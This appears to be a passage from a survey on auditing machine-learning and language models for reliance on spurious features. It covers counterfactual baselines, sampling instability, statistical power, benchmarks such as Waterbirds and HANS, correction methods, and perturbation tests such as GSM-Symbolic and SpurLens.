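Flips that match the baseline can also matter in practice. If a hospital's model changes one diagnosis in seven when only the patient's gender changes, those patients get different diagnoses whether the model is responding to gender or to the wording. Either way, the model fails counterfactual invariance. The baseline is still useful for deciding how to repair the model. If paraphrases flip as many diagnoses as gender swaps do, training the model to ignore gender would leave most of the instability in place.

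### Choosing the baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. A matched paraphrase tests whether the model responds more to the feature than to rewording in general. But changing the same number of words doesn't make two edits equally important. Changing a gender term at the start of a case may affect the model more than changing "somewhat", simply because the gender term describes the patient.

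An edit of the same kind that leaves the feature unchanged is a closer match than a paraphrase, which changes other words in other places. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name associated with the same race and gender. Like the comparison of DaQuan with Jabari, this measures how much the model responds to a new name when race stays the same.

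An auditor who suspects that the editing tool leaves traces can run the baseline through the same tool, as Reber and colleagues did with double rewriting. If the claim is that the model is less reliable than a physician, physicians are the right comparison.

### When the model disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had models make six decisions about each of 16 invented patients and repeated every case up to ten times without changing anything. The main model gave different answers in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision the prompt had left undefined. Across six models,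 the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

They call this rate the instability floor. For a yes-or-no decision with probability p of "yes", two runs disagree with probability f = 2p(1 − p). If an edit changes the probability from p to p + δ, the expected flip rate is

½[f(original) + f(edited)] + δ²

Suppose the edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 0.4. Two answers sampled from the same prompt would differ 42% of the time for the original prompt and 48% for the edited one, so the average floor is 45%. The expected flip rate between the original and edited prompts is 46%. A real effect of ten percentage points therefore adds only one point to the flip rate.

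Measuring the floor on the original text alone can be worse. If an edit raises the probability of an answer from 0.8 to 0.9, the original's floor is 32% but the expected flip rate is 26%. The edit has a real effect, but because it makes the model more certain, the auditor sees fewer flips than reruns of the original would produce.

A test that counts flips in each direction avoids this problem. If the edit has no effect, changes from "no" to "yes" should be as common as the reverse. McNemar's test calculates how unlikely the observed imbalance would be by chance. It can still miss effects that cancel across patients, which can be found only by running the model repeatedly on each version.

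Auditors can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time. This eliminated disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of zero also changes what the audit measures. If an edit moves the probability of an answer from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips every time at temperature zero, but in ordinary use the edit would change only about two decisions in a hundred. The audit should therefore use the same settings that people will use in practice.

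Comparing an edit with reruns of the same prompt isn't a substitute for comparing it with paraphrases. In the triage experiment, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 had no significant effect compared with paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the drop isn't entirely due to the change of baseline. In other audits, the effects are much larger than the variation between reruns. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports an average shift of 15.0 percentage points on a triage task, compared with 1.1 points between two runs of the baseline.

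Free-text answers have no fixed list of options to count, so *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) proposes sampling several responses to each version of the prompt and measuring how similar they are. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the samples at random between the two versions. If the observed difference is larger than almost all of the differences after shuffling, chance is an unlikely explanation.

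### More runs or more cases

Repeating a prompt averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't make a small set of cases more representative. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes these two sources of error as prediction noise and data noise. Suppose the true effect varies between cases with variance 0.01, and randomness adds a variance of 0.09 to a single run. With n cases and k runs of each, the standard error of the mean effect is

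√[(0.01 + 0.09/k)/n]

Running 100 cases ten times gives a standard error of 0.014. Running 1,000 cases once takes the same number of model calls and gives 0.010. New cases are therefore better than repeated runs if the auditor can get them and wants only the average. The auditor needs repeated runs to find out which individual cases the edit affects.

Repeated runs of the same case should not be counted as separate cases in the analysis. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with six cases of their own and ran each five times per patient identity, which gave 30 pairs for every comparison. Six cases can produce only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of positive and negative differences. Even if all six differences have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which is too high to pass a correction for their seven comparisons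 with a white man, however many times they run each case. They therefore relied mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases for their second study.

Using several paraphrases of one question raises the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with it by resampling whole questions, which keeps each question's paraphrases together.

### Testing many differences at once

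An audit of several groups, models and measures soon involves hundreds of tests, so it needs a correction for chance findings, as UNMASK's search for patterns did. A Bonferroni correction prevents most false findings but makes real effects harder to detect.

The result also depends on which tests the auditor groups together. Young and Matthews compared patients of four races and two sexes across 17 models, some of them tested in several settings. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's, across the seven comparisons within each model, setting and outcome. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often.

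Both groupings are valid. An auditor asking whether any of these models is biased needs to correct for the tests on all of them, while a hospital that uses only one model needs to correct only for the tests on that model. The auditor should choose the grouping before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to pick whichever gives the answer they prefer.

### How many pairs an audit needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating in advance whether an evaluation is large enough to test the hypothesis of interest. For paired data, the usual formula is

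n = (2.80 × s/δ)²

Here δ is the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ.

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether gender swaps flip at least two percentage points more answers than paraphrases do. For each question, the difference is 1 if only the gender swap flips the answer, −1 if only the paraphrase does, and 0 otherwise. In the invented split of the MedQA results, 147 of 919 questions flipped under exactly one edit, which is 16%. The standard deviation is therefore about √0.16, or 0.40, and the auditor needs

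n = (2.80 × 0.40/0.02)² = 56² = 3,136 questions

An audit that used different questions for the two edits would have a standard deviation of about 0.50 and need about 4,900 questions for each edit. Detecting the observed gap of 0.8 points would take 19,600 pairs. With 919 questions, the smallest gap the auditor could detect 80% of the time is 3.7 points.

The triage experiment had only 100 cases and a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the answers flipped under just one of the two edits, a flip-rate test could reliably detect only an excess of at least about 11 points. The divergence is more sensitive, so its null results for gender are stronger evidence against an effect than the flip rate's.

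### Showing that an effect is small

With enough data, an auditor can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter, which is a stronger result than failing to detect one. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between minus and plus that margin, the auditor can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin.

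Young and Matthews did this for pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. On the Q-Pain cases, all 238 differences between patient groups were within half a point, and 237 were within a quarter of a point. The results for opioids were less precise. Of the 238 differences in how often a model offered them, 229 were within 10 percentage points but only 170 were within 5. Some of those small differences were also uninformative, because more than half of the model settings offered opioids to at least 95% of the white men, so almost no increase was possible for another group.

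## Benchmarks for classifiers with known spurious features

Making and checking edited pairs takes a lot of work, so researchers often use benchmarks, which are public datasets with a spurious feature that has already been identified. They use them mainly to compare training methods meant to reduce reliance on such features. Most of these benchmarks compare a model's accuracy across groups of inputs and don't test whether its answer to a given input changes when the spurious feature is edited, so a score is weaker evidence about reliance than a counterfactual pair.

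### Five common benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto images of oceans, lakes and forests from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, half of each type are on water and half on land.

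Sagawa and colleagues made two more benchmarks by sorting existing data. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The model predicts whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. According to the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. For MNLI, they sorted the sentence pairs by whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

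CivilComments is a similar benchmark made up of online comments. The usual version has over 400,000 comments, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists the eight identities the dataset tracks: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. A model might call a comment toxic because it mentions one of these identities.

HANS is a challenge set for models trained on data such as MNLI. In every sentence pair, all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, but the first entails the second in only some pairs. A model that treats shared words as proof of entailment will misclassify all the pairs without entailment.

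| Benchmark | The model predicts | Spurious feature | Source of the test groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Existing photographs, sorted |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation word | Existing sentence pairs, sorted |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | Existing comments, sorted |
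| HANS | Entailment or not | Shared words | New pairs that all share their words |

### Worst-group accuracy

A group is one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups and MNLI has six. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group:

min over y and z of P(f(X) = y | Y = y, Z = z)

The table uses the real sizes of the Waterbirds training groups and invented accuracies for two models.

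| Group | Training images | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 80% | 88% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 60% | 84% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% | 90% |
| **Average, weighted by training images** | | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| **Average, all groups equal** | | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| **Worst group** | | 60% | 84% |

Model E does better on the weighted average but worse on the other two measures. Waterbirds on land are so rare that if E got them all wrong, its weighted average would fall by only 0.7 points. Real models show the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network with ordinary training scored 98.1% on the Waterbirds benchmark with the training weights, 88.1% with equal weights and 70.7% on its worst group.

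Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on training details that have little effect on average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds with three different setups. Standard settings gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%, and a single pass through the data gave 93.8% and 6.7%. The standard network had memorised its rare training examples, which helped a little with new ones. The other two networks couldn't memorise them and did worse on the rare group.

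Sagawa and colleagues also tested Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the group that currently has the largest error. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds but only 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. Stopping early raised these scores to 86.0% and 88.3%, although it had lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy when the smallest groups have few images. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% on them has a margin of error of nearly five points either way. Taking the minimum across groups also lowers the score. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on each of four groups of 180 images, its lowest measured accuracy would average about 88%.

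### Pasting, writing and sorting

Waterbirds involves an intervention, because its makers chose each bird's background. But each bird appears on only one background, so the benchmark resembles a randomised trial more than a set of counterfactual pairs. If the choice of background was unrelated to the bird, the gap between Model E's 95% accuracy for waterbirds on water and 60% on land estimates how much the land background lowers its accuracy. Swapping the backgrounds would change the model's answer for between 35% and 45% of the waterbirds, but identifying which ones would require edited pairs.

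CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments only sort existing data, so their groups can differ in ways other than the spurious feature. A low score for blond men doesn't prove that the model uses gender, because their hair may be harder to tell from light brown.

The MNLI groups are even harder to interpret, because an entailment that contains "never" may take more work to recognise. HANS keeps the feature fixed and varies the correct label, as a test of a necessary feature should, but this required writing new sentences, which differ from MNLI's in more than their labels.

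### One shortcut, two verdicts

Joshi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained two language models on MNLI and tested whether each relied on word overlap, using HANS and a subset of MNLI's own test pairs. In the MNLI subset, more than 80% of the words in the second sentence also appear in the first. These are the accuracies:

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, other pairs | MNLI subset, entailment | MNLI subset, other pairs |
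|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on word overlap on HANS, where its accuracy is 43.7 points lower when the answer isn't entailment than when it is. The gap is only 3.5 points on the MNLI subset. Joshi and colleagues explain that the HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" or the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model that has never learned how "probably" changes a sentence's meaning may fall back on word overlap only in sentences that use it.

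The MNLI subset could be too easy, though. Its overlap is only partial, and some of its contradictions probably contain a word like "not", so a model could get them right through a different shortcut. Neither gap cleanly measures reliance on word overlap. But RoBERTa-large does better than BERT-base on both sets, so they are more useful for comparing these models than for judging how serious the problem is.

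### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

Training methods rank differently on different benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined 22 methods on eight existing benchmarks. In previously published results, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. DFR (deep feature reweighting), which retrains only a network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

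Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they calculate how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task:

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)]

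The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on examples from small groups. A high K means this extra weight greatly improves predictions for the worst group. The last column below shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as the difference between their K values grows, so a higher figure is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Decline in agreement |
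|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-9 backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

The ImageNet-9 benchmark fails all three requirements because it has no clear worst group. This doesn't undermine the background gap, which can be measured without a worst group. MNLI fails only the third requirement, and the evidence for that is weak. The test for that requirement compared each benchmark with all the others, including text benchmarks with image benchmarks, but Bell and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that K values from BERT can't be compared with those from an image network. That leaves CivilComments as the only suitable comparison for MNLI, and one comparison can't show a trend.

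They also tested a rule for choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its K, finding the benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. On eight test datasets, this rule gave the best or equal-best result in five cases. But it did badly on one of the others, scoring 72.3% where another rule scored 80.0%. Its average over all eight was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always using the method with the best average on valid benchmarks. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but this evidence doesn't show that it beats the simpler one.

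Bell and colleagues object to CelebA for a different reason. They argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking, because it links hair colour to a binary gender that an outside annotator assigned. Researchers still use it, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) describes CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments as widely used and tests its method on all three.

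### Help from group labels

Methods also differ in how much information they use about the spurious feature. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them into those that use group labels during training, such as Group DRO, those that use them only on the validation set, and those that never use them. Developers use the validation set, a separate part of the data, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If they choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, they are already using information about which feature the model should ignore.

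Waterbirds makes choosing a model's settings unusually easy. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They point out that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make the choice harder and noisier.

Group DRO can help even without labels for the exact spurious feature. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for five other attributes. One of these, wearing lipstick, is closely related to gender, so choosing it still required someone to suspect that gender mattered. The other four, including eyeglasses and smiling, were distractions. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these five attributes, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

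Different tuning may also help explain why a method's scores vary between papers. Group DRO scored 86.0% on Waterbirds in the original paper with early stopping and 84.8% in the comparison by Bell and colleagues. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), it scored 91.6% and DFR scored 92.3%. That 0.7-point gap between methods is much smaller than the 6.8-point range of Group DRO's scores across the three papers.

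A high worst-group score can also depend on which examples make up the rare group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and most of the methods it tested did notably worse. One method had slightly outscored the paper's own method on the original data but lost about 35% after the change.

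### Help from earlier training

Researchers usually start with pretrained networks rather than train from scratch on these benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both pretrained on much larger datasets. This pretraining can compensate for information missing from the benchmark.

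In a harder version of Waterbirds, every training bird is on its matching background, so nothing in the labelled images indicates whether the label refers to the bird or the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) nevertheless reports a worst-group accuracy above 90%, using models that had already learned to match images with text and training them further to ignore backgrounds. The paper leaves DFR out of this comparison because DFR needs examples from the rare groups.

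A score on Waterbirds depends on the starting network as well as the method meant to remove the shortcut. To separate their effects, a study would have to apply the same method to networks that differ only in their pretraining. Comparing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large on HANS doesn't do this, because RoBERTa-large is also bigger. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) also raises the possibility that some methods now do well on the standard Waterbirds because researchers have adapted them to it.

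### Several shortcuts at once

The benchmarks so far test one kind of spurious feature at a time, but real data can contain several. UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, tests two at once. The label is the type of car, and both the background and an object next to the car usually match it. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these features often increased reliance on the other.

Suppose the background and a second object in each picture both match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. A method that balances only the backgrounds makes them useless for predicting the label, but the object still predicts it 95% of the time, so it is the easiest substitute for the classifier to learn. A tester who measured worst-group accuracy only for backgrounds would miss this and conclude that the method had worked. Balancing both features requires pictures in which neither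 matches the car, and only one in 400 is like that.

### Hard groups chosen from a model's mistakes

Some benchmarks define their hard groups by a model's own errors. CounterAnimal groups natural photographs of animals by background, and its hard backgrounds were chosen because CLIP models lost accuracy on them. Choosing them this way finds CLIP's weaknesses efficiently, but it biases comparisons with other models against CLIP.

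Suppose two models each do badly on a different ten of forty backgrounds. A benchmark built from the first model's ten will show a large drop for that model and little or none for the second. Building it from the second model's ten would reverse the result. Contrast sets avoided this problem because their editors worked without seeing any model's answers. A fair comparison on CounterAnimal would need hard backgrounds chosen without reference to either model, or from the mistakes of both.

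### Correction with eight counterexamples

The standard benchmarks also contain more counterexamples than many developers will have. CelebA, for example, has 1,387 blond men in its training set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared five correction methods using far fewer counterexamples. They used nine versions of five image datasets. Eight had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The spurious features were background brightness, the opacity of a watermark, gender, and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals. The ninth was a real set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which size predicts maturity but isn't a valid criterion for it.

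They first trained an ordinary network on each version from random starting weights, then tried to repair it. Besides Group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.
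- CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The table averages their results over the nine versions. Group-average accuracy gives every group equal weight.

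| Method | Group-average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Best group average | Best worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistently effective method. Its lead is clear on the group average but small on the worst group, where it came first on fewer than half of the versions. On one version of the tissue images, CFKD left the group average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why.

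The comparison also favoured CFKD, which Bender helped invent. CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data, and no other method had access to such a network. DFR had to use images that the network had already seen, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. On most versions there were only 32 of these images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before DFR began, leaving little to learn from them. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR. They chose the setup so that every method would repair the same network with the same data, which is a fair test of what to do when no more data are available. The results don't contradict DFR's high scores on the full Waterbirds dataset.

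Choosing settings was nearly a matter of luck. When a rare group has only two validation images, classifying one more correctly raises the average accuracy across groups by 12.5 points. On the follicles, where the rare groups were larger, the P-ClArC settings that did best in validation scored 76.6% on the test images, and a small change to those settings would have raised this to 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings and was more sensitive to them. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per version, so it's unclear how much the rankings would change on a second run.

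### Finding the groups automatically

Developers usually don't have group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to produce them with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). SpRAy makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the network's answer, then groups similar heatmaps. For example, if a network classifies some smiles by the mouth and others by a watermark, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate clusters.

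SpRAy worked well when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. For four of the nine versions, including both that used gender, it produced no usable labels. On one version with watermarks, it put 30 images in a group that had ten members, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender had to pick out the clusters by eye. They knew what to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

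Some of the failures revealed other possible shortcuts. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped a few pictures that had a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. In the photographs of blond and non-blond people, it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they couldn't measure whether any of the corrected networks still relied on them.

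## Tests for language, multimodal and reward models

Delzer and Bender trained every network in their comparison, so they knew which features predicted the label. An auditor of a large language model rarely knows this. Developers seldom publish the vast collections of text and images they use to train these models, and most of that material has no labels. The auditor therefore can't count how often a word occurs with a label, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, and must either guess which features might mislead the model or infer them from its mistakes.

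A language model's answers are also harder to score because it writes free text. Testers therefore usually ask for a number, a yes or no, or one of several options, and a program extracts the answer from the response.

The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. If a model can solve 80% of the questions of some kind and has memorised the answers to half of the public ones, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% on the public questions and 80% on new versions of them. The score drops because memorisation inflated the public result, not because the new versions are harder for the model.

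### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the first price rises to $0.80, the answer should change to $33, but a new name or place should leave it unchanged.

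They also made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. These are the scores of five of the 25 models:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

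Changing only the names moved scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was near the top of the range of scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this might be due to contamination. They also hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The drops from new names and numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The significance test in the paper treated each model's original score as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued for a test that allows for the uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under those assumptions, though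 they doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point. The agreement between 21 models doesn't rule out chance either, because all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do worse on the new versions.

A better analysis uses the fact that an original and its 50 versions share a template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

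log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β × (1 for a new version, 0 for an original) + u

Here u is the difficulty of the template, and β measures the effect of the new names and numbers. The uncertainty estimate comes from resampling whole templates 2,000 times. The effect was significant for only eight of the 20 models, before any correction for multiple testing.

They also found that the numbers tend to be larger in the new versions than in the originals, an off-target change that makes the arithmetic harder. To adjust for this, they summed the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question and included the total in the equation. The effect of the new versions was then no longer significant for four of the eight models. For phi-2, one of the other four, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic.

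With only 100 originals, the analysis could have missed a moderate drop in the other 12 models. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. But the reanalysis undermines the general claim about reasoning, since a model that makes mistakes with larger numbers may still have set up the problem correctly.

### When an irrelevant clause looks relevant

The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be sampling error. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

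The interpretation of the GSM-NoOp results depends mainly on whether the added clauses were irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The new clauses lowered accuracy about as much as the original ones had.

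GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and kept only the 117 that could not. It rejected a clause saying that some goods had been on sale for €12 the month before, because a reader might wonder which price to use. It kept one saying that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most two points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36%, with the same result.

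GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because it was also in the original test. Its drop of about 32 points in 2024 disappeared on the filtered questions, so the choice of clauses strongly affects the result even for the same model. The rerun therefore can't show how much newer models have improved at ignoring irrelevant clauses.

But the filter used a language model to decide which clauses were irrelevant, so it may have removed exactly the clauses that mislead language models. Human judges would have been a better check. Some of the original failures also look like plain mistakes. One question lists the current prices of some school supplies, asks for the total, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

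Scoring can also create false failures. The rerun took the last number in each response as the answer, so "190 kiwis, including 5 small ones" would count as 5. An added clause that contains a number makes this error more likely.

Apple released the questions with new names and numbers, so later models may have trained on them. A high score on those questions is weaker evidence in 2026 than in 2024, and an auditor would do better to generate new versions from the templates. But the new versions would still change only the names and numbers, so a model that had memorised the method for each template could still do well.

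### Objects and their usual surroundings

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. If it has seen many fire hydrants on streets, it may report a hydrant because it sees a street. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Llama-3.2 whether images contained a fire hydrant. The model recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

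The researchers could not count the hydrants in the model's training data, so they asked GPT-4 which things usually appear near each object. GPT-4 listed 32 candidate cues per object, then removed unsuitable ones, such as a screen for a laptop, because a screen is part of a laptop. For each remaining cue, the object detector OWLv2 ranked a large set of photographs by its confidence score for the cue being present. The model answered three versions of the yes-or-no question about the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. For each object, the researchers reported the cue with the largest gap between the two groups.

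The table gives the average share of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with 100 photographs in each group.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
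| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

SpurLens compares different natural photographs with and without the cue, so they aren't counterfactual pairs and may differ in other ways. Hydrants in warehouses, for example, may be harder to see, like the distant birds on water. But natural photographs have the advantage that they contain no editing traces.

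Picking the largest gap also exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of photographs, and none of the 20 unrelated cues that remain for that object affects it. With 100 photographs in each group, the largest of the 20 gaps would average about eight points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the signals were statistically significant, so selection probably explains only part of the gaps. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the cue on half the photographs and measuring its gap on the other half. They also warn against using the results to compare models directly.

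In another experiment, which was closer to an intervention, the researchers deleted the parts of the image data that showed the object and asked whether it was there. Qwen2-VL answered "yes" for 35.3% of the COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The surroundings may have suggested the object, but so may the outline left by the deleted parts. Qwen2-VL also answered "yes" for 5.5% of completely black images, which have no surroundings to suggest an object.

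### Starting from the model's mistakes

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from a model's errors to find misleading cues. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They were looking for errors such as answering that it is raining when the image shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine.

GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its errors to such cues, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, the team generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 questions, each with its original image and ten generated images with the cue.

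| Model | Original images | Generated images with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
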